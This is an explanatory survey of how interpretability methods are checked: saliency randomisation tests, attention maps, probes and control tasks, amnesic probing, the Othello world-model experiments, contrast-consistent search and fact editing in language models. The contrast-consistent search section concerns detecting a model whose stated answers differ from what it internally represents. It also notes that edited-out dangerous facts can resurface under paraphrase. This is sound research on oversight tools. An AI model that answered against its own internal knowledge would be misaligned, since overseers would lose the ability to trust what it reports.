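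Other researchers still judge the maps by eye. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that papers on detecting AI-generated images typically show a few maps as illustrations, so readers can't tell whether a map is informative or just reflects a tendency to highlight certain positions. It reports a negative result for heat maps on this task but acknowledges that several methods beat a random baseline on photographs of objects.

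Some saliency methods produce maps that don't reflect the trained model. Anyone who relies on a map therefore has to show that it does, for the particular method, model and way of displaying the scores.

### What a map can miss after passing

A pass shows only that the map changes when the weights do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, calls both randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. In practice, a map that passes may still not help anyone find a fault in a model.

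Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately training faulty models. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to every training image of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

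When the researchers knew about the tag and gave the model images containing it, the maps did highlight it. Guided backpropagation's maps were closest to the ideal map on hand X-rays, with a similarity score of 0.81, against 0.65 to 0.67 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation also scored highest, at 0.61, for highlighting the tag when the model did not use it. Both results would make sense if guided backpropagation redraws sharp edges, because a printed tag has many of them. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

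Detecting a faulty model is harder when the auditor doesn't know the cue and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and normal models on such images and concluded that the maps gave no warning, but their numbers are less clear. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for the three methods other than guided backpropagation. That is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But an auditor with only one model would have nothing to compare its maps with.

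Their experiment with 200 people is more convincing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. The median rating for the faulty model was 4 without any explanation. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned that the model might rely on a false cue. The median fell below 3 only in the group that received this warning and used a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

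*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a popular group of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

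Suppose someone wants to know from the scores whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. The theorem says that, for any rule they use,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of answering correctly when the output falls, and specificity is the probability of answering correctly when it rises. Each is calculated for the model on which it is lowest. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on these attribution scores can exceed 0.5 on both.

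To see why, take a model *f* with one input, and compare an input of 1 with a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the score to equal *f*(1) − *f*(0). Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 1.2 at an input of 0.8, then falls to 1 at an input of 1. The score is 1 for both models, but increasing the input near 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible class of models always contains such pairs, because changing a model's behaviour far from the input can produce any score without affecting its behaviour nearby.

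The theorem is about the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and another local method did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to random guessing on images.

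The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues rules out inferring a model's local behaviour from scores that also depend on a distant baseline. They also prove that the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a feature, for small enough changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore overstates the theorem when it says that no attribution method satisfies intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. The theorem also doesn't address using scores only to divide up the difference from the baseline.

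Their alternative is to change the feature and see how the model's output changes. For ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs of the model would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how quickly the output can change. That many runs is practical for most image classifiers, but someone has to suspect the watermark first.

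### Running the whole pipeline on a random network

Randomisation tests can be used to check any interpretability method, not just saliency maps. Like the dead salmon in the brain scanner, a network with random weights can serve as a null model, meaning a comparison system known to lack what the method is meant to detect.

*The Dead Salmons* shows this using BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The paper tested 300 sentences from film reviews for correlations between the network's activations and whether each review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, but correcting for the number tested should remove most of them. A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. This problem is harder to remove because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can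 learn that the pattern for "dreadful" goes with bad reviews.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on many random networks and count how often they do as well as the trained one:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high as the trained one) / (number of random networks + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons* applies this to three probing results:

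| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review, from BERT | every layer does better | no layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech, from BERT | every layer does better | only the middle layers do better |
| Location of a named place, from a small language model | every layer does better | the final layers do clearly better |

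The sentiment probe's accuracy is no evidence that training gave BERT information about sentiment, though BERT may still have that information.

Which parts to randomise depends on the claim. For the place names, the experimenters randomised the model's layers but kept its trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before processing. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Randomising the whole network would have shown that training mattered, but not whether the layers added anything to what the embeddings already contained.

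The same test has exposed problems in newer methods, including sparse autoencoders, which find apparently interpretable features in random language models. Researchers should put the random network through every step they used for the trained one, including choosing examples and displaying the result. Integrated gradients, for example, passed or failed depending on whether researchers took absolute values before plotting.

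## Checking that the model uses what a probe or attention map shows

If a probe does better on a trained model than on networks with random weights, it has probably found something that training put into the activations. But the model may not use that information. Attention maps have a similar limitation, because a network can give a word a large weight without relying on the word's content.

### Attention weights that could have been different

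In the text classifiers of the late 2010s, an encoder turned each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state, *h*. The network then computed a weight *α* for each word, with all the weights adding up to 1, and classified the text from the weighted average:

prediction = *f*(*α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + …)

Researchers often drew the weights as a heat map over the words and concluded that the heavily weighted words were responsible for the prediction.

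If attention explains a model's predictions, it should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different attention weights should give different predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested both, mostly using a BiLSTM, an encoder that reads the text in both directions. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradients averaged only 0.37, and the correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. For a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradients was about 0.65.

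They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both. Changing the weights did affect some predictions, such as when the classifier found diabetes in a patient's hospital notes, perhaps because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

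This can happen because the encoder, a BiLSTM, can carry information from any word into the hidden state of any other. Suppose it has copied "this review is negative" into the hidden states of two words, so that both equal −1. The weighted average is then −1 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that no trained network had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and run a separate search for each text. For an average film review of 179 words, the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. Attention also hardly mattered on some of the datasets, which makes them unsuitable for testing whether it explains anything. On one news task, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that giving every word the same weight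 lowered the F1 score (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) only from 0.964 to 0.960.

They ran a fairer version of the search by training a whole network to imitate the original network's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This worked, though less well than searching separately for each text. On film reviews, one network scored 0.905, about the same as the original, while its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69.

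Their last test used attention weights to guide a simpler model that saw each word in isolation:

| Source of the weights | F1 on film reviews |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.905 |
| Network trained to have different attention | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but a word can help predict the label even if the original network didn't rely on it. The last row also supports Jain and Wallace, because it comes from a working classifier whose attention map highlights words that predict the label poorly.

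The two teams agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that their results should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. An auditor needs a faithful one. The general claim that attention shows what the model used is refuted. It is more defensible for simple encoders, where each weight applies to one word's information.

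*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) tries to repair attention maps by removing the component of the weights that has no effect on the weighted average. Two sets of weights that give the same average then give the same map, but a position in the map may still carry information from other words.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) also object mainly to that mixing. They tried to use attention in language models to study how the models relate a word like "Labradoodle" to "dog". They report that by the middle layers, the activations at a word's position no longer closely resembled the word's original embedding. They also report that attention maps still looked linguistically sensible after they shuffled the embeddings or added noise. The paper gives no figures for either finding. The result about attention maps is still a good reason not to judge them by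 eye. The result about activations is weaker evidence, because a layer could change a word's activations a lot without removing the information about which word it was.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) looked at cases where a language model was told not to produce a particular word. Average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases, so no one could tell from the average attention map whether the model was about to obey. Averaging over many attention heads (the units that each compute their own set of attention weights) could hide a difference in a few of them.

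### What a probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the basic method. They froze a trained image classifier, recorded the activations *h* at one layer, and trained a separate linear classifier to predict the image's class:

probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Only the probe's parameters, *W* and *b*, change during training, so the probe doesn't affect the model. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

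The probes measured how easily a linear classifier could extract the class from each layer, not how much information about the class the layer contained. Later layers can't add to the information in the image, because a layer can only pass on or lose what it receives. Making the information easier to extract doesn't always require training. In a small network for recognising digits, layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

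Alain and Bengio described a probe as a way to test whether part of a model contains information about some factor. Other researchers went further and used probes to infer which information models rely on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy challenged this trend in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020).

A probe can predict a model's output from a neuron that the model doesn't use. For example, a network might have two neurons, *wired* and *spare*, that always have the same activation, either 1 or −1. The output equals *wired*'s activation, and the connection from *spare* to the output has a weight of zero. A probe on *spare* predicts the output with 100% accuracy, but setting *spare* to zero doesn't change the output.

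Like the unconnected neuron added to the XOR network, *spare* is readable but unused. The model still uses the property, because the output reads it from *wired*, so ablating *spare* shows only that this copy doesn't matter. To test whether the model uses the property at all, a researcher has to remove every copy.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the answers instead of finding them in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They took a normal task, labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, and made a control version by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label. Every occurrence of a word had the same label. There is no linguistic pattern to find, so a probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined

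selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise nearly all the random labels. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe of this kind scored slightly higher on random behaviour (93.0) than on real grammar (92.3).

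Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to identify each word.

Control tasks also assume that the activations can't contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. It tested a probe that adds a trained prompt to the model's input. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The random labels depend only on the word, and activations normally contain information about the word, so a high control score isn't entirely due to the probe.

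A control is most useful when it tests for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a particular hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

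Abdelhalim and colleagues ran a similar control on word embeddings. They trained models to predict properties that people associate with everyday concepts, then shuffled the properties. Real properties scored 0.25 on one dataset and 0.74 on another, while shuffled ones scored 0.10 and 0.30. These results don't support the paper's claim that shuffled properties scored nearly as well as real ones. The size of the gap matters because it shows that some of the apparent success, but far from all of it, came from the structure of the data.

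They also replaced each concept's category, such as "animal", with a random one, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They take this as a sign that the method ignores meaning. But they left every other property unchanged, so one would expect a small drop even if the method did use meaning.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the way to tell whether a representation really encodes a property. Selectivity helps answer that question, but it can't show that the model uses the property. In the two-neuron network, a simple probe on *spare* could be perfectly selective even though the network doesn't use that neuron.

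### Properties a model has no use for

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether a probe could find a property that didn't help a model do its task. They trained models to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the models choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other models on the same amount of ordinary data.

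The probes then had to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would score 50%. They scored between 78% and 83% on the models trained only on past-tense sentences, and between 80% and 83% on the others. Results were similar when the probes had to tell whether the subject or object was singular. Ravichander and colleagues used different verbs in the probes' training and test data, so the probes couldn't have succeeded by memorising verbs.

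Much of the information came from the models' word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When one type of model started with random embeddings instead, its tense score fell from 82% to 61%. Even then, the score was almost the same whether or not tense had varied in the training data.

Ravichander and colleagues got the same result in a simpler setting, a synthetic task where the model had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into half the strings at random. It had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe detected it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller models kept less of this information.

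These experiments therefore refute the claim that a model uses whatever a probe can read. They show that we should expect a high probe score whether or not the property was useful. They don't prove that tense had no influence on the models' answers, since a network can respond to something that never helped it. Ravichander and colleagues add that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, because a model can't use information that isn't there.

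### Removing the property

If a model uses a property, removing it should hurt. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a test. They trained a linear probe for the property, which gives a direction *w* in the space of activations, and then removed that direction from every activation vector:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*, where *w* has length 1

After they removed one direction, another probe could often still find the property along a different one, so they repeated the removal until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. This also removes spare copies of the property, but only those a linear probe can find.

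They applied the method to BERT, which had learned by filling in hidden words. Removing anything from the activations may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
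| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
| Grammatical role | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

A probe could read parts of speech and phrase endings from BERT about equally well, but removing information about parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 24 percentage points, while removing information about phrase endings lowered it by 1.5. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy much more on words like "the" (from 82% to 17%) than on nouns (from 43% to 34%). The result for grammatical role doesn't show that BERT uses it, because the method had to remove so many directions that nothing was left.

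Elazar and colleagues say that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries at this point in the network. They base this mainly on a version of the test where the input included the word BERT had to predict. Accuracy there was 94% and rose slightly after the phrase-boundary information was removed. But a model can predict a word that is already in its input with little use of grammar. In the table, where the word was hidden, removing phrase endings did slightly more damage than removing random directions. This suggests that BERT's last layer relies on phrase boundaries, but very little.

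As a second control, after removing a property, they gave the model the correct label for it and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, they took this as evidence that losing the property had caused the damage. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech, types of name and phrase boundaries.

### How removal can mislead

The removal test assumes that the probe's direction contains the property and nothing else the model needs. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this assumption can be false even when a probe could get perfect accuracy from the property alone.

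Their illustration is a model that predicts a person's profession and ignores gender. Suppose it has two neurons, *job* and *gender*, and its output depends only on whether *job* is positive or negative. The numbers below are made up to show the problem:

| *job*, *gender* | Share of people | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | 0, 0 |
| −1, −1 | 40% | 0, 0 |
| −1, 3 | 10% | −2, 2 |
| 1, −3 | 10% | 2, −2 |

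A probe could predict gender perfectly from the *gender* neuron alone. But common training methods produce the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. If the probe uses only *gender*, the nearest people are 1 unit from the boundary. If it weights *gender* and *job* equally, they are √2 (about 1.41) units away, so the trained probe uses both.

Removing that direction sets *job* to 0 for 80% of people. The model then does no better than chance on those people, so its overall accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the model had been using gender.

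Restoring the correct gender label wouldn't reveal the mistake. If we code the label as 1 or −1 and retrain the output layer on *job* plus the label, the model classifies everyone correctly again. Accuracy recovers because gender is correlated with profession in this data, not because the original model used gender.

Kumar and colleagues checked that this happens in real models. They trained classifiers only on examples where a given property never varied, so that the classifiers did not use it, and then removed the property. One classifier looked for contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of words like "never". If these words were correlated with contradiction in the data used for removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Accuracy on two tasks with tweets fell below 60%.

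Stopping the removal early could make a classifier use a property that the original classifier had ignored. In a task about number words, the property was sentence length. At one stopping point, changing the length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

These results cast more doubt on amnesic probing when removing a property lowers the model's performance. The model may have used that property or something correlated with it that was also removed, a risk Elazar and colleagues acknowledged. A result where performance stays the same is more trustworthy because removing too much can't explain it, but it covers only linear information at the layer tested.

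### A case where the intervention worked

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games of Othello. Othello players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them. The model saw only lists of moves, such as "E3", and learned to predict a legal next move. Its predictions were illegal only 0.01% of the time.

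Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% error on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a random network. That difference rules out the possibility that the probe was working out the board by itself from the moves.

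To test whether the model used the board state that the probe decoded, the researchers changed the model's activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square altered. They had to do this at several consecutive layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the original square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

| Boards | Errors per case without the change | Errors per case with the change |
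|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a real game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy. Many kinds of damage could make a model worse at Othello, but it's hard to see how damage could make it produce the legal moves for a particular new board. The results on impossible boards are especially convincing, because the model can't have seen any games that led to them.

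Li and colleagues thought the representation was essentially nonlinear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported linear representations in the same model. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation doesn't exist in the form the probe tests for.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. They call this considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. The result makes the finding more general, but accuracy is evidence only that the board is present in a model, and the evidence that the model uses it still comes from interventions.

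### A search for what a model knows

Safety researchers would like to use a model's activations to find out what it represents as true, in case its output differs. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't need labels.

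For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they made one text that ended in "Yes" and one that ended in "No". They ran both through the model and adjusted the activations to remove the average difference between the two endings. They then trained a probe to give each text a probability of being true, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), with a loss that rewards consistency and confidence:

loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

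The first part is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. The premise was that few features other than truth would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get zero loss on contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set *p*(yes) to 1 and *p*(no) to 0 if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

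The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. With ordinary prompts, CCS was good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%, and many of the probes learned to identify the added word perfectly.

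In a more realistic test, the prompt described someone called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave Alice's opinion of the review. The probes learned her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another test, the prompt described Alice's general views without giving her opinion on each example. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, and almost half of them still learned Alice's opinion on the relevant examples.

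The failure matters even though Farquhar and colleagues planted the distractions, because a safety team would want to use CCS on questions where it has no answers to check against. The team couldn't tell whether a probe had found the truth or the opinion of some character in the text. Simpler methods that look for the most prominent difference between activations gave similar results, which suggests that the consistency requirement contributed little to the results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to CCS's implicit assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between the two endings.

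The claim that consistency singles out knowledge has been refuted, but the narrower claim that CCS can find the right answers on some ordinary datasets has not. Even where CCS finds the right answers, an intervention is needed to show that the model uses the CCS direction when it answers.

### A procedure for claims about use

Suppose a probe on a chatbot's activations can tell whether the user is a child, and a team wants to claim that the chatbot uses this information when it refuses requests. Based on the cases above, the team could check this claim in five steps.

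1. Baseline. Train the same probe on copies of the network with random weights, and on the words of the conversation alone. If the word "homework" predicts the answer just as well, the team may have found only that word.

2. Control task. Think of the likeliest shortcut and give it random labels. If children mostly ask about certain topics, give each topic a random label and see how well the probe learns those. Choose a probe that does well on the real task and badly on this one.

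3. Removal. Remove the property from the activations and count refusals, then do the same with an equal number of random directions. Also try the removal on a model that the team has trained not to use the property. If that model's refusals change too, the method is removing something else. If refusals don't change in the chatbot, repeat the test at other layers before concluding that it doesn't use the property.

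4. Intervention. Write down the expected result first. Changing the activations from "adult" to "child" should make the chatbot refuse requests that are unsuitable for children, and changing them back should undo this. If it starts refusing requests for pancake recipes, the direction probably has more to do with refusing than with age.

5. Side effects. Check whether the same change affects the chatbot's fluency, its accuracy on unrelated questions, or what other probes read. Then edit the conversation itself so that only the user's stated age is different. This leaves the network in a state that it could reach in normal use, so if the two tests disagree, the edited conversation is the better guide to how the chatbot will behave.

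## Checking that an intervention isolates the mechanism

Interventions gave the best evidence in the Othello experiments, but conclusions drawn from them also depend on assumptions. Researchers have often assumed that a model stores knowledge where an intervention has the largest effect, that a part has no role if removing it changes nothing, and that a patch with the expected effect acts along the direction the model normally uses. Amnesic probing went wrong by removing more than the intended property, but the problems below can arise even when an intervention changes exactly what the researcher meant to change.

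### Ablation and patching step by step

Activation patching copies a component's activations from a run on one prompt (the source) into a run on another (the base). The later layers then run as usual. The patch's effect is the difference between the resulting output and the output of an unpatched run on the base prompt.

Ablation follows the same steps, but the replacement carries no information about the prompt. It can be zero, the component's average activation over many prompts (mean ablation), or its activation on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation).

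The choice of ablation method can change the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and the next layer subtracts 5, so the output is −1 or 1. On an input where the output should be 1, zero ablation gives −5 and mean ablation gives 0, neither of which the network normally produces. Resample ablation gives −1 half the time and leaves the output at 1 otherwise, so the researcher has to average over many replacements.

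### Where a model stores a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues used patching to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Such models alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process each word's activations separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle":

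1. In the clean run, they saved all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean activation vector, at a chosen word and layer.

The effect of that vector is

effect = *P*(Seattle, restored run) − *P*(Seattle, corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only one type of layer's contribution at that word recovered up to 6.6 points for feed-forward layers and 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

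Restoring a vector shows that information passes through that point, but not that the weights there store it. If layer 1 looks up "Seattle" and layers 2 and 3 only pass it on, restoring the activations after layer 2 brings back the right answer even though layer 2 stores nothing. Meng and colleagues partly dealt with this by freezing the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values. Restoring the earliest layers then had little effect, so later feed-forward layers must have been processing what they received. But this doesn't identify which layer stores a particular fact.

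They tested their hypothesis by editing weights. Their method, ROME, treats a feed-forward layer's output matrix *W* as a memory in which a vector *k* for the subject retrieves a vector *v* for what the model knows about it. In its simplest form, the edit is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so if *v* makes the later layers produce "Paris", the edited model outputs "Paris" as the Space Needle's location. ROME adds a correction that limits the damage to other facts. On one benchmark, edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that these layers store facts. But the formula works for any matrix *W*, whether or not *W* stored the old fact.

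If editing works because it changes the stored fact, it should work best where tracing locates that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reproduces correctly. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method normally edit. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible.

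| Used to predict ROME's success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, ROME's default, edits even worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

This comparison has a ceiling problem because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The ceiling also limits what ROME's success can show, since an edit that works at almost any layer can't reveal where the fact was.

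A successful edit therefore does not confirm where a model stores a fact. Tracing is still evidence of where the activations carry information during a run, but Hase and colleagues consider that a different question from where to edit. They suggest that information builds up over many layers and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well, which makes the weak link between tracing and editing less surprising.

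For the same reason, a developer who edits a dangerous fact in a model and sees the answer change shouldn't conclude that the knowledge is gone. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that the original answer can return when someone paraphrases the question.

### When removing a part changes nothing

Suppose a unit's output is *y* = max(*A*, *B*), where *A* = 5 and *B* = 4.

| Set to zero | *y* |
|---|---|
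| Nothing | 5 |
| *A* | 4 |
| *B* | 5 |
| Both | 0 |

Ablating the inputs one at a time gives effects of 1 and 0, but ablating both gives an effect of 5. Someone who tested only single ablations would conclude that the output hardly depends on either input.

Researchers met this problem in a circuit in GPT-2 Small. In the indirect object identification task, the model reads a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". It should continue with "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a set of attention heads, including some that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated the main copying heads, backup heads took over much of the copying.

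McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They measured changes in the logit of the model's top answer, which is its score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the logits come from the final total. This allowed them to separate two effects of ablating a layer:

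- The direct effect is the change in the logit if every other layer keeps its normal output.
- The total effect is the change when later layers respond to the ablation.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though disruption to later layers could have made it larger. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. Across 1,209 factual prompts, such changes made up for about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model.

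Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the model to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues also found them in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components and so favours networks that still work when a component fails, but they did not test this.

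Compensation also happens when researchers ablate a single attention head on ordinary text, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found in several model families. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right word's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied so much from one word to the next that no simple correction would work. Sometimes ablating the head even raised the right word's logit.

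Part of the explanation is that a language model divides the residual stream by a number that reflects its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and the other contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the right word's logit is 10, the head adds 0.5 to it, and the smaller divisor multiplies the rest by 1.02. Without the head, the logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. With a multiplier of 1.06, the logit would rise to 10.07.

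Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. The rescaling depends on the type of ablation. On the words where one head's direct effect was greatest, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

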